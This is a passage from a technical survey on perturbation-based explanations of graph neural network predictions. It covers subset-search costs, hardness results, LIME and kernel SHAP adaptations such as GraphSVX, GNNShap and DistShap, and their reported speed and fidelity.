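| Facebook | 858 | $2 \times 10^{258}$ | 7,043 |

At one millisecond per pass, testing every subset of edges takes about nine hours for 25 edges, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. For the Facebook page with 7,043 edges, the number of subsets has 2,121 digits. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more edges in the same time.

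Molecules are a more manageable case. An average molecule in MUTAG, with about 20 bonds, has about a million subsets, which take 17 minutes.

Computation graphs grow quickly with the number of layers. If every node has $d$ neighbours and their neighbourhoods don't overlap, $L$ layers reach $d + d^2 + \dots + d^L$ edges. With ten neighbours per node, that is 10 edges for one layer, 110 for two and 1,110 for three.

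Real graphs can be much worse than this estimate. Cora has 3.9 incoming edges per node, so the formula predicts 19 edges for two layers, far fewer than the 159 that Akkas counted. One reason is that a highly cited paper is a neighbour of many other papers and brings all its own edges into each of their computation graphs. Averaged over every node of an undirected graph, the two-layer count is the mean degree plus the mean squared degree, and a few very large degrees can dominate the second term. (Akkas used the first 100 test nodes, not a random sample, so they may also be untypical.)

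In link prediction, the output depends on the neighbourhoods of two nodes. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this roughly doubles the number of edges, which squares the number of subsets.

Many subsets are redundant, because an edge makes no difference once its path to the target is broken. Suppose that $t$ has five neighbours and each of those receives messages from five further nodes, which gives 30 edges and about a billion subsets. If the edge from a neighbour to $t$ is missing, the five edges into that neighbour don't matter. Each neighbour is therefore either cut off or connected with one of $2^5 = 32$ combinations of its incoming edges, which makes 33 possibilities. For all five neighbours there are $33^5$, or about 39 million, and evaluating them takes 11 hours instead of 12 days. The growth is still exponential, however. With six in place of five at both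 levels, skipping the redundant subsets only reduces the time from 139 years to 2.4 years.

### Requiring a connected subgraph

Another way to shorten the list is to consider only connected subgraphs, as SubgraphX does. How much this helps depends on the shape of the graph. The table shows how many sets of nodes form a connected subgraph in three graphs with 20 nodes each.

| Graph | Connected node sets | With at most five nodes |
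|---|---|---|
| Path | 210 | 90 |
| Star | 524,307 | 5,055 |
| Complete graph | 1,048,575 | 21,699 |

A path of 20 nodes has only 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 connected sets of nodes, because each is fixed by its two ends. In a star of the same size, any selection of the 19 outer nodes is connected if it includes the centre, which gives $2^{19}$ sets, plus the 19 single outer nodes. In a complete graph every non-empty set is connected, so requiring connectedness rules out nothing. Citation networks contain many star-like neighbourhoods around highly cited papers, whereas atoms in a molecule have few bonds each.

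Requiring the explanation to be a connected subgraph can also exclude the right answer. Lu and colleagues give the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a molecule with two separate NO₂ groups. If a network's prediction depends on NO₂, the explanation should contain only those two groups, but no connected subgraph can contain both without including other atoms.

These counts are for sets of nodes, where each set includes every edge between its nodes. Counting sets of edges can give far larger numbers. For example, a complete graph with 20 nodes has 190 edges, and so $2^{190}$ edge subsets. Lu and colleagues still prefer to select edges, because selecting nodes can't select two sides of a triangle without the third.

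### Limiting the size as well

Limiting the number of nodes makes a much bigger difference, as the last column of the table shows. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of finding all connected subgraphs with at most $B$ nodes at

$$\Theta\big(|V|\,D^{2B-2}\big)$$

where $D$ is the largest degree in the graph. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the true number matches the formula up to a constant factor, both from above and from below. This is wrong for a path. With 20 nodes and $B = 5$, the formula gives 5,120, but only 16 connected sets have exactly five nodes and only 90 have five or fewer. As $B$ rises, the formula quadruples at each step, while the number of connected sets of that size falls.

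The formula is an upper bound that comes from counting walks. Every connected set of $B$ nodes contains a tree with $B - 1$ edges, and a walk around the tree crosses each edge twice, so it has $2B - 2$ steps. There are $|V|$ possible starting points and at most $D$ choices at each step. Different sets give different walks, but most walks don't trace a tree with $B$ nodes, so the formula greatly overcounts the sets. *Local Quantum Fault Tolerance Without Expansion* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, uses the same argument and presents the result only as an upper bound.

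The bound is loose even for the worst graphs. *Left and right convergence of graphs with bounded degree* (2010) proves that the number of connected sets of $k$ nodes containing a given node is at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\binom{kD}{k-1}$$

For fixed $k$, this grows as $D^{k-1}$, with half the exponent of Zhang and colleagues' formula. For $D = 10$ and five nodes, it gives 46,060 sets per target node, while their formula gives 100 million. With one pass per set and a millisecond per pass, the 46,060 sets take 46 seconds.

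Exhaustive search is practical for small explanations. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) evaluated every connected subgraph without cycles that contained the target node and had at most five nodes. On Cora and CiteSeer, this took no more than three seconds per node on average on an ordinary computer. The search can't find explanations above the size limit, and in their tests on CiteSeer, raising that limit brought the subgraph's prediction closer to the original one.

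### Skipping candidates

Even if deleting a set of edges leaves the prediction unchanged, deleting only some of them may change it. An explainer that skips these smaller sets to save time could therefore miss a correct counterfactual explanation. *RACE* (2026) checked every possible set of deletions in 120 small computation graphs. In 60 of them, some set of deletions changed the prediction, but deleting one more edge changed it back.

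EiG-Search, by Lu and colleagues, scores each edge by how much the output changes when that edge alone is removed, then ranks the edges and tests the top two, the top three and so on. This leaves about $m$ candidates instead of $2^m$, so the search is feasible even with 7,043 edges. But if either of two edges is enough to support a prediction, both score zero and rank below edges that matter much less.

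### Why graphs are harder to group than images

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, far more parts than most computation graphs have. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to perturbed inputs. To perturb an image, it groups the pixels into a few dozen regions of similar colour and hides whole regions. Even 50 regions have about $10^{15}$ subsets, but LIME needs only a modest sample of them because its simple model has one weight per region.

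Grouping pixels works because neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to the same object. In a table, each column has the same meaning in every row. Graphs have no equally natural units. Two neighbouring nodes may affect a prediction in different ways. Distance doesn't divide the nodes into useful regions either, because in a two-layer network every relevant node is within two steps of the target. Standard clustering can find densely connected groups, but the network may not treat each group as a unit.

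Some methods instead use motifs, which are small patterns chosen in advance, such as carbon rings and NO₂ groups. If five motifs cover a molecule with 20 bonds, there are 32 coalitions rather than about a million. GraphSHAP (a different method from GraphSHAP-IQ) scores each motif in this way, and MotifExplainer also starts from a list of subgraphs. Akkas objects that finding suitable motifs requires expertise in each task, and Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of MotifExplainer. Chemists have a long list of functional groups, but there is no comparable list for citation networks. Methods limited to a fixed list also can't show that a neural network relies on half a ring, or on an accidental pattern that no expert thought to include.

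### What the hardness results prove

Qiu and colleagues note that checking a candidate subgraph takes only two forward passes, one on the subgraph and one on the rest of the graph. But it is difficult to find the smallest subgraph that satisfies this check.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, which requires every graph that contains the explanation to receive the same class. Under this definition, a sufficient explanation may not exist. In MUTAG, 14 per cent of the molecules are subgraphs of a molecule with the opposite label. If a classifier reproduces those labels, even the whole molecule is not a sufficient explanation for these molecules. Images of a fixed size and rows of a table don't have this problem, because no complete image or row contains another. Under the weaker definition given earlier,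 the whole graph is always a sufficient explanation.

For counterfactual explanations, *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* proves that finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. It uses a graph with a node for each set and each item, and an edge between each set and the items it contains. Another node $v$ has no edges, and the GNN labels it positive only if it can reach every item. If the only permitted change is to connect $v$ to set nodes, the fewest edges that flip its label correspond to the smallest set cover.

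This proof doesn't cover methods that only delete edges, because its construction allows only additions. It also assumes a GNN that tests whether every item is reachable, without showing how to build one.

Stronger results about features exist for ordinary neural networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, finding the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction unchanged when the others take fixed baseline values is NP-complete. With $n$ features, getting within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size is also NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. That factor is almost the worst possible, because returning all $n$ features is never more than $n$ times too large.

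If the prediction must hold whatever values the other features take, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains NP and probably harder problems. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that finding the smallest change that flips the prediction is NP-hard.

These results apply to GNNs when the explanation is a set of features, since a GNN on a single node can be an ordinary neural network. They don't directly cover explanations that are sets of edges.

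Other proofs in the GNN literature concern different tasks:

- Qiu and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to check whether an explanation survives any $k$ changes elsewhere in the graph. Their proof is for APPNP, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible changes. If each node may gain or lose only a few edges, they give a polynomial-time method.
- *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) looks for patterns that summarise explanations across many graphs. Checking such a summary is NP-complete, because it involves testing whether one graph contains another.

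Suppose a perturbation method uses only the network's outputs, and exactly one of the $2^m$ subsets changes the prediction. If the other outputs give no hint of which subset it is, the method may have to test nearly all of them. Trained networks rarely behave this way, and methods that sample coalitions or follow gradients save computation by assuming that they don't. These methods can therefore miss a joint effect that an exhaustive search would find.

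## Fitting a simple model to sampled subgraphs: LIME and SHAP on graphs

An explainer can avoid testing every subset by running the network on a random sample of them and fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate's parameters serve as the explanation. In the simplest case, the surrogate is a linear formula with one coefficient per edge plus a constant. For a computation graph with 159 edges, the average in Akkas's Cora sample, it has only 160 numbers to estimate, so a few thousand forward passes can be enough.

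### LIME's procedure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. To explain one prediction, LIME takes these steps:

1. Switch off a random selection of the input's parts, and repeat this to get $m$ altered inputs. A list $x_k$ of 1s and 0s records which parts of the $k$-th input are still on.
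2. Run the classifier on each altered input and record its output $y_k$.
3. Give each altered input a weight $\pi(x_k)$, which is larger the closer that input is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted data, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero.

With the Lasso, a common choice of penalty, the last step means finding the intercept $w_0$ and the coefficients $w_i$ that minimise

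$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi(x_k)\Big(y_k - w_0 - \sum_i w_i x_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer parts in the explanation.

The three-edge example is small enough to use all eight subsets. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear formula has coefficients of 0.3 for c→a, 0.3 for a→t and 0.2 for b→t, and an intercept of −0.05. These coefficients equal the Shapley values, but the formula is off by 0.15 on all eight scores because it has no term for the joint effect of c→a and a→t. For example, it gives the full graph 0.75 instead of 0.9 and the empty graph −0.05 instead of 0.1.

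The closeness weights can change the explanation substantially. If they fall so steeply that only the full graph and the graphs with one missing edge count, the coefficients become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. These are the drops from removing each edge alone, so they count the joint effect twice. If the weights hardly fall, the coefficients are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 again. There is no general rule for choosing between these extremes.

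The penalty also distorts the coefficients. In the equally weighted example, a penalty just strong enough to drop b→t also shrinks the other two coefficients from 0.3 to 0.1. The coefficients keep their order, but their sizes no longer measure how much the edges contribute.

Sampling adds random error. With 100 random subsets, each coefficient in the example would typically be off by about 0.03, and halving that error takes four times as many forward passes.

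### Joint effects of three or more edges

The equally weighted fit matches the Shapley values only when joint effects involve at most two edges. Suppose a three-layer network gives node $t$ a score of 1 if the path d→c→a→t is complete, and 0 otherwise. If a given edge is present, one of the four combinations of the other two completes the path, so the average score is 1/4. If the edge is missing, the score is always 0. The fit therefore gives each edge a coefficient of 1/4. Each edge's Shapley value is 1/3, because the edge added last raises the score from 0 to 1, and each edge is last in a third of the orders.

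The equally weighted fit gives each edge $1/2^{k-1}$ of a joint effect of $k$ edges (the Banzhaf value in game theory), while the Shapley value gives each edge $1/k$. This difference can change how the edges rank. Suppose a network adds 1 to a molecule's score only if a ring of six bonds is complete, and 0.05 if some other bond is present. The fit gives each ring bond 0.031, so the other bond ranks first. The Shapley value of each ring bond is 0.167, so all six rank above the other bond.

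### LIME with masked edges

Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted LIME to graphs by treating each edge as a part. Their version perturbs each edge with probability $p$ by multiplying the messages along it by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken an edge without removing it. The weight of a perturbed graph is

$$\pi(x_k) = \exp\left(-\frac{(n - \|x_k\|_1)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

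where $n$ is the number of edges and $\|x_k\|_1$ is the sum of their multipliers. The weight depends only on how much is missing in total, so losing one edge entirely counts the same as losing half of two edges. A Lasso fit then gives each edge its coefficient.

Kasanishi and colleagues tested the method in three ways. In BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached, the correct explanation of a house node is its house. In QM9, a collection of small molecules, the GNN had to recognise aromatic molecules, so the correct explanation is the benzene ring. The score in both tests is the share of top-ranked edges that are correct. The correct explanations are not known for a co-author network, a network of Amazon products and Cora, so for these they removed the five top-ranked edges one after another and measured the area under the curve of the GNN's falling output, where a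 larger area is better.

| Method | House edges found | Ring bonds found | Cora | Coauthor | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Removing one edge at a time | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Kasanishi and colleagues call LIME "the most efficient explainability method" for real-world tasks in their abstract, but this mostly refers to accuracy. They timed LIME only against removing one edge at a time. LIME took 1.0 seconds on Cora and 79 seconds on Amazon, while removing edges took 3.6 and 705 seconds. They give no times for saliency or GNNExplainer, but saliency is almost certainly faster than LIME because it needs only a gradient calculation.

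The time saved also suggests that LIME used few samples. Removing edges one at a time takes one pass per edge. If a pass took about as long in both methods, LIME made roughly one pass for every nine edges on Amazon. Ordinary regression can't estimate more coefficients than it has samples. The Lasso can, but only by assuming that most are zero.

Kasanishi and colleagues attribute LIME's accuracy to perturbing several edges at once, which accounts for interactions between them. The table only weakly supports this, since removing one edge at a time did slightly better on all three real networks. They attribute LIME's poor result on the houses to the lack of node features, which they say leaves the edges with no meaningful information to carry. But removing single edges found 80 per cent of the house edges in the same graph, so the edges did matter to the model.

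### GraphLIME and its structural extension

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) uses the nodes within a few steps of the target as its sample and, despite its name, doesn't mask any part of the graph. It records each node's features and the class probability the GNN gives it, then selects the features that best account for the differences in probability. The result is a list of features, such as words in a paper, with no nodes or edges.

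The surrogate is HSIC Lasso, which can detect non-linear relationships. HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. For each feature $k$, the method builds a table $K^{(k)}$ of how similar every pair of sampled nodes is in that feature. Another table, $L$, contains the similarity of their predictions. HSIC Lasso then tries to rebuild $L$ from a few of the feature tables:

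$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar{L} - \sum_k \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho \sum_k \beta_k$$

The bars mean that the tables have been centred and scaled. The first term adds up the squared errors over all pairs. The features with the largest $\beta_k$ form the explanation. If two features carry the same information, the method tends to keep only one of them, since the other's table would add little.

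GraphLIME needs only one forward pass, because running a node classifier on the whole graph gives the predictions for all neighbours. But the sample can be tiny. According to Akkas's counts, the pruned computation graph of a test node in Cora has 46 edges on average, and so at most about 46 other nodes. GraphLIME would have to choose among 1,433 features from those nodes alone.

A more basic problem is that GraphLIME measures associations without perturbing the input. If neighbouring papers in the same class share a word that the GNN ignores, GraphLIME can still select that word.

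Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME by adding ten random features to Cora and PubMed and training a GNN on the result. Over 200 explanations, GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely selected a random feature, while ordinary LIME usually selected one to four. The test is useful, but it can't reveal the problem of the ignored word because random features have no association with the class.

In another test, they labelled 30 per cent of the features untrustworthy and simulated users who had to decide which predictions to trust. For a GraphSAGE model on Cora, with ten features per explanation, GraphLIME reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 95.3 per cent, LIME 89.3 and GNNExplainer 77.6. Only the GraphLIME and LIME scores can be compared fairly, because the simulated users followed a different rule for GNNExplainer. With GNNExplainer, they rejected a prediction if its explanation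 contained any untrustworthy feature, whereas with GraphLIME and LIME they rejected it only if removing those features changed the prediction of an approximating linear model.

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023) returned to perturbation in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*. Their method, StGraphLIME, removes random nodes or edges from the graph, or adds noise to node features, and runs the GNN on each altered graph. The similarity tables compare these altered graphs instead of neighbouring nodes. The table for node $v$ has a 1 for each pair of graphs that both include $v$ or both lack it, and a 0 for every other pair. HSIC Lasso then selects the nodes whose presence best accounts for the changes in the prediction.

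Selecting nodes independently can scatter the explanation across the graph, so there are two variants that favour connected groups. One selects whole groups of nodes, which come from random walks or from chemical knowledge. The other needs no groups in advance and adds the penalty

$$\mu \sum_{(u,v) \in E} |\alpha_u - \alpha_v|$$

where $\alpha_v$ is the importance of node $v$. This pushes neighbouring nodes towards equal importance.

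StGraphLIME's clearest advantage over SubgraphX appeared on synthetic graphs with two hub nodes. The GNN had to detect the hubs, so a good explainer should rank both at the top. The three versions of StGraphLIME put both hubs in the top two in 75 to 83 per cent of graphs. SubgraphX never did, because it returns only connected subgraphs and the hubs are not neighbours. On MUTAG, SubgraphX had the best fidelity, and StGraphLIME beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

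These results depended on tuning. For the hub tests, Toyokuni and Yamada used validation graphs with known correct explanations to choose the strength of the penalty, and the best value ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 1. Someone explaining a real network has no such graphs for tuning.

StGraphLIME also has trouble with large samples. Most of the tests used 201 graphs per explanation, the original and 200 altered copies, so each node needs a table of 201 by 201 numbers. With 10,000 samples and 159 edges, the tables would contain 16 billion numbers. (Toyokuni and Yamada write that memory grows with the square of the number of nodes or edges, but by their own definition of the tables, it grows with the square of the number of samples.)

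They also warn that removing nodes or edges can create off-distribution inputs, so they perturbed only the features in the MUTAG test.

### Bayesian networks and GNNs as surrogates

PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network as its surrogate. In this kind of diagram, arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. According to *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021), PGM-Explainer replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with their averages over the whole graph and leaves all edges in place.

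PGM-Explainer then looks for a small Bayesian network that fits the recorded changes in the prediction. To keep the search manageable, it considers only the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting the target. The Bayesian network can show that two nodes influence the prediction together, which a list of coefficients can't. However, the search is slow, and the explanation doesn't give a single number for each node's contribution.

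Akkas lists RelEx, by Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, as another surrogate method. RelEx samples connected subgraphs around the target node and trains a second GNN, the surrogate, to reproduce the original network's outputs on them. It then learns a mask on the surrogate, which provides gradients even when only the original network's outputs are accessible. But nobody can read an explanation directly from a GNN's parameters, so the surrogate itself needs explaining. The final mask can be wrong either because the surrogate imitates the original network badly or because the mask explains the surrogate badly.

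### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, part of the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, is the same kind of regression as LIME with no penalty and with special weights. For $n$ players, a coalition $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, since the denominator is zero for both. The intercept must therefore equal the output with nothing present, and the coefficients must add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs. When the model is fitted with these weights on all $2^n$ coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

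A step in Duval and Malliaros's proof shows why these weights work. For any two players $i$ and $j$, the weights of all coalitions of a given size that contain $i$ but not $j$ add up to $1/n$, whatever the size. So every coalition size counts equally when the regression compares two players. The Shapley value has the same property, because in a random order a player is equally likely to join at any position.

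For the path d→c→a→t, the infinite weights fix the intercept at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at 1. The three edges are interchangeable, so each correctly gets 1/3. In the three-edge example, the coefficients stay at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the intercept moves from −0.05 to 0.1, the true score of the empty graph.

The weights of individual coalitions are extremely uneven. For a computation graph with 30 edges, they are as follows:

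| Edges present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.033 | 13.1% |
| 2 | 435 | 0.0012 | 6.8% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.000088 | 4.7% |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | 0.0000000008 | 1.7% |

Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so coalitions with 29 edges have the same weight as those with one, whereas LIME's weights favour graphs close to the original. A trained GNN may never have seen anything like a nearly empty graph, so off-distribution inputs are likely to be a worse problem for kernel SHAP than for LIME with a steep weighting.

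Regression also uses each forward pass efficiently, because every coalition contributes to the estimate for every player. EdgeSHAPer, a method for molecules by Mastropietro and colleagues, estimates each edge separately by drawing random coalitions, running the network with and without the edge, and averaging the differences. According to Akkas, each sampled difference takes two passes, and the process starts again for the next edge. With 100 samples per edge, a molecule with 20 bonds needs 4,000 passes, and a computation graph with 159 edges needs 31,800.

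### GraphSVX

GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, applies kernel SHAP to nodes and features together. The players are the nodes around the target and the target's own features.

GraphSVX cuts excluded nodes off from the graph, which creates a problem for distant ones. If a coalition contains $c$ but not $a$, the path c→a→t is broken and $c$ can't affect the target. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it neutral features. On two synthetic datasets where distant nodes matter, this improved performance by 19 per cent on average. (The main text says that the neutral features are average values, but the pseudocode copies the target's features instead.)

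To reduce the number of coalitions, GraphSVX samples nodes and features separately. It tests sets of features with all other nodes cut off, and sets of nodes with all features present. With ten nodes and ten features, there are $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ coalitions rather than about a million. This method assumes that the contributions of features and nodes can be separated, so it can't show that a feature matters only in combination with a particular neighbour.

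GraphSVX takes 90 per cent of its samples from the coalitions with the highest weights, starting with those that contain no players or all of them, then those with one player present or one missing, then those with two present or two missing, and so on. The remaining 10 per cent are random coalitions, most of which contain about half the players. Each sample keeps the weight from the formula, so with 30 players, a coalition of 15 has about one forty-millionth of the weight of a coalition of one. The random samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit.

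The accuracy results don't clearly support Shapley values. On Tree-Cycles, a synthetic dataset where the correct explanation is a ring of six nodes, GraphSVX's accuracy rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000 and 0.87 with nearly all coalitions. More samples should bring the coefficients closer to the true Shapley values, so the errors at 1,500 samples probably happened to favour the ring. High accuracy on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that a method estimates Shapley values well.

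Duval and Malliaros also found that leaving out the empty and full coalitions usually gave the same explanations. The ranking of nodes can stay the same even if the coefficients no longer add up to the prediction.

### GNNShap

GNNShap treats the edges of the computation graph as players and computes their values in four steps.

GNNShap first removes edges whose messages can't reach the target node. On the Facebook dataset, this reduced the average number of edges per test node from 7,374 to 948.

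GNNShap sets the number of samples for each coalition size in proportion to that size's share of the total weight. For 30 edges and 25,000 samples, coalitions with a single edge would get 3,264 samples. Only 30 such coalitions exist, so GNNShap takes each one once and reassigns the surplus to other sizes. Coalitions of 15 edges get 421 samples plus part of the surplus. GNNShap then splits each size's whole weight among the samples of that size, so mid-sized coalitions have a real influence on the fit, unlike in GraphSVX. It also adds the complement of every coalition it draws, which halves the work of sampling. It allows duplicates because checking for them took time and did not clearly improve fidelity.

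**Running the network.** If a coalition contains no edge into the target, the output must equal that of the empty graph, so no forward pass is needed. This was true of 23 to 29 per cent of coalitions, depending on the dataset. GNNShap processes the remaining graphs in large batches on a graphics processor (GPU). For 100 explanations on Cora, running the graphs one at a time took 519 seconds, while batching took 6.7 seconds. Across the six datasets, batching was 12 to 104 times faster. The actual gain is somewhat larger, because the batched times also include the other three steps of the explanation.

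**Solving the regression.** Let $M$ be the table of sampled coalitions, with one row per sample and one column per edge, $W$ the diagonal matrix of their weights, and $\hat{y}$ the list of outputs. The Shapley estimates are

$$\phi = (M^\top W M)^{-1} M^\top W \hat{y}$$

Inverting the matrix in brackets becomes slow for large graphs, so GNNShap fits the regression by gradient descent if there are more than 5,000 edges.

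The forward passes still take most of the time. On PubMed with 10,000 samples, they took 4.0 of about 5.2 seconds, while the regression took 0.9 and sampling 0.1.

### Speed and fidelity

Akkas compared GNNShap with other methods on the first 100 test nodes of six datasets, using a two-layer GCN and averaging over five runs. The table gives the results for Cora. Fidelity+ measures the effect of removing the ten most important edges, and Fidelity- measures the effect of removing the least important 30 per cent.

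| Method | Seconds for 100 nodes | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity- (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.35 | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| PGExplainer | 0.40, plus 22.5 for training | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 6.7 | 0.206 | 0.009 |
| GNNShap, 50,000 samples | 22.6 | 0.206 | 0.008 |
| GraphSVX's sampling inside GNNShap | 24.1 | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| GNNExplainer | 96.4 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
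| PGM-Explainer | 733.7 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| GraphSVX | 908.5 | 0.178 | 0.074 |

GNNShap was 136 times faster than GraphSVX on Cora, and between 72 and 245 times faster on the other datasets. It was also more faithful by both measures, except on PubMed, where GraphSVX had a Fidelity+ of 0.138 and GNNShap 0.136. Saliency was much faster than either, but its Fidelity+ on Cora was about half GNNShap's.

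The row with GraphSVX's sampling inside GNNShap helps separate the effects of engineering and sampling. This version used 10,000 samples, ten times as many as GraphSVX, but ran 38 times faster, so most of the speed comes from the batching and pruning. GNNShap's way of choosing coalitions made a large difference only to Fidelity-, while Fidelity+ was nearly the same with either sampling method. This may be because the Fidelity- test keeps 70 per cent of the edges, and GraphSVX's sampling mostly leaves out coalitions of that size.

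The comparison favours GNNShap in some respects. Akkas both designed the method and ran the tests. Saliency, PGM-Explainer and GraphSVX score nodes, so Akkas gave each edge the average score of its two ends, which must have lost some detail. GraphSVX's paper reports times much closer to GNNExplainer's. On four synthetic datasets, GraphSVX took 2 to 8 seconds per node and GNNExplainer took about 7. On Akkas's Cora sample, GraphSVX took 9 seconds and GNNExplainer took 1. The two papers used different graphs, sample sizes and hardware, so neither ratio holds in general.

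The first 100 test nodes of Cora also have larger computation graphs than usual, with 159 edges on average, against 46 for the test nodes as a whole. On PubMed, the averages are 245 and 82. Explaining a typical node would probably take less time than the times in the table, and the gaps between the methods could be different.

Akkas acknowledges that GNNShap gives no guarantee on the error of its Shapley values. Increasing the samples from 10,000 to 50,000 barely changed the fidelity scores, which suggests that the top and bottom of the ranking had settled but doesn't show that the individual values were accurate. The largest computation graph in the Coauthor-Physics dataset has 10,530 edges, so a regression on 10,000 samples has fewer equations than unknowns, and many different sets of values fit the samples equally well.

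More samples did help on larger graphs. Akkas tested GNNShap on Reddit, a network of posts, where computation graphs averaged 7,238 edges. Increasing the samples from 10,000 to 50,000 raised Fidelity+ from 0.061 to 0.066 and the time to explain 100 nodes from 178 seconds to 851. GNNExplainer took 102 seconds but had a Fidelity+ of only 0.003. Neither PGM-Explainer nor GraphSVX finished a run within five hours.

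A later paper, *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025), averaged each edge's GNNShap values over all the predictions that use the edge, then deleted the edges with the lowest averages from the whole graph. Deleting 80 per cent of the edges in Cora lowered the GCN's test accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Shapley values have an advantage because they can be negative, which marks edges that reduce the probability of the predicted class. GNNExplainer and many other methods give only non-negative scores, so their scores don't distinguish such edges from helpful ones. The benefit varied, however, and all the explainers performed about equally well with a GCN on CiteSeer.

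This test required an explanation for every node in each dataset, and GraphSVX could not finish PubMed or Coauthor-CS within ten hours.

### Sampling on many GPUs

The coalitions don't depend on each other, so several GPUs can share the forward passes. *DistShap*, a June 2025 preprint by Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, introduced a version of GNNShap that does this. The published paper, *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (2026), reports tests on up to 128 GPUs.

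Each GPU receives a copy of the computation graph and generates its own share of the coalitions. It draws each coalition together with its complement. Each pair contains $n$ edges in total, so every GPU processes the same number of edges and none has to wait long for the others. The GPUs need to communicate only during the regression, which uses an iterative method, conjugate gradients, so that they exchange lists of $n$ numbers at each step instead of an $n \times n$ matrix. This communication took about 2 per cent of the regression time.

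On the smaller graphs, DistShap had almost the same fidelity as GNNShap, as expected, since both use the same estimator. Explaining 50 nodes of Coauthor-CS took DistShap 16 seconds on eight GPUs and GNNShap 105 seconds on one. The larger tests used nodes with 50,000 to 100,000 edges in their computation graphs and 600,000 samples per node, and GNNShap ran out of memory on them. Going from 8 GPUs to 128 made DistShap 11 to 13.5 times faster, compared with 16 times for perfect scaling.

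| Method, 50 nodes of Reddit | Seconds | GPUs | Fidelity+, top 30 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.4 | 1 | 0.024 |
| DistShap | 171 | 128 | 0.202 |
| GNNExplainer | 1,092 | 1 | 0.085 |
| PGM-Explainer | 6,393 | 1 | 0.017 |

DistShap was more than six times as fast as GNNExplainer, but it used 128 times as many GPUs. Its 50 explanations took about six hours of GPU time, compared with about 18 minutes for GNNExplainer's. Akkas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. Spreading the work across GPUs produces each explanation sooner but doesn't reduce the number of forward passes. The 50 Reddit nodes required 30 million passes, or fewer if DistShap, like GNNShap, skips coalitions that cut the target off completely.

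GraphSVX did far worse here than in the earlier tests. On Coauthor-CS, its Fidelity+ for the top ten edges was 0.002, compared with 0.060 for GNNShap. In the GNNShap paper, the scores on the same dataset were 0.189 for GraphSVX and 0.228 for GNNShap. The new test used only nodes with at least 1,000 edges in their computation graphs. With that many edges, a limited sample covers little more than the coalitions with one or two players present or missing.

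DistShap's abstract describes it as the first method to scale to GNN models with millions of edges. The largest computation graph in Reddit has 37.8 million edges and fits in a GPU's memory, but none of the Reddit nodes that were explained had a computation graph with more than about 100,000 edges. A regression needs at least as many samples as edges to have a unique solution, so 600,000 samples would be far too few for the largest graph.

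## Learning a mask by gradient descent, per prediction or once for all

LIME and SHAP choose their perturbed graphs without using the network's responses to earlier ones. An explainer with access to the network's gradients can instead start from one mask and improve it step by step, because the gradient shows how a small change in each edge's weight would change the output. GNNExplainer repeats this process for every prediction. Amortised explainers, such as PGExplainer, train a second neural network that produces a mask for any prediction in one step.

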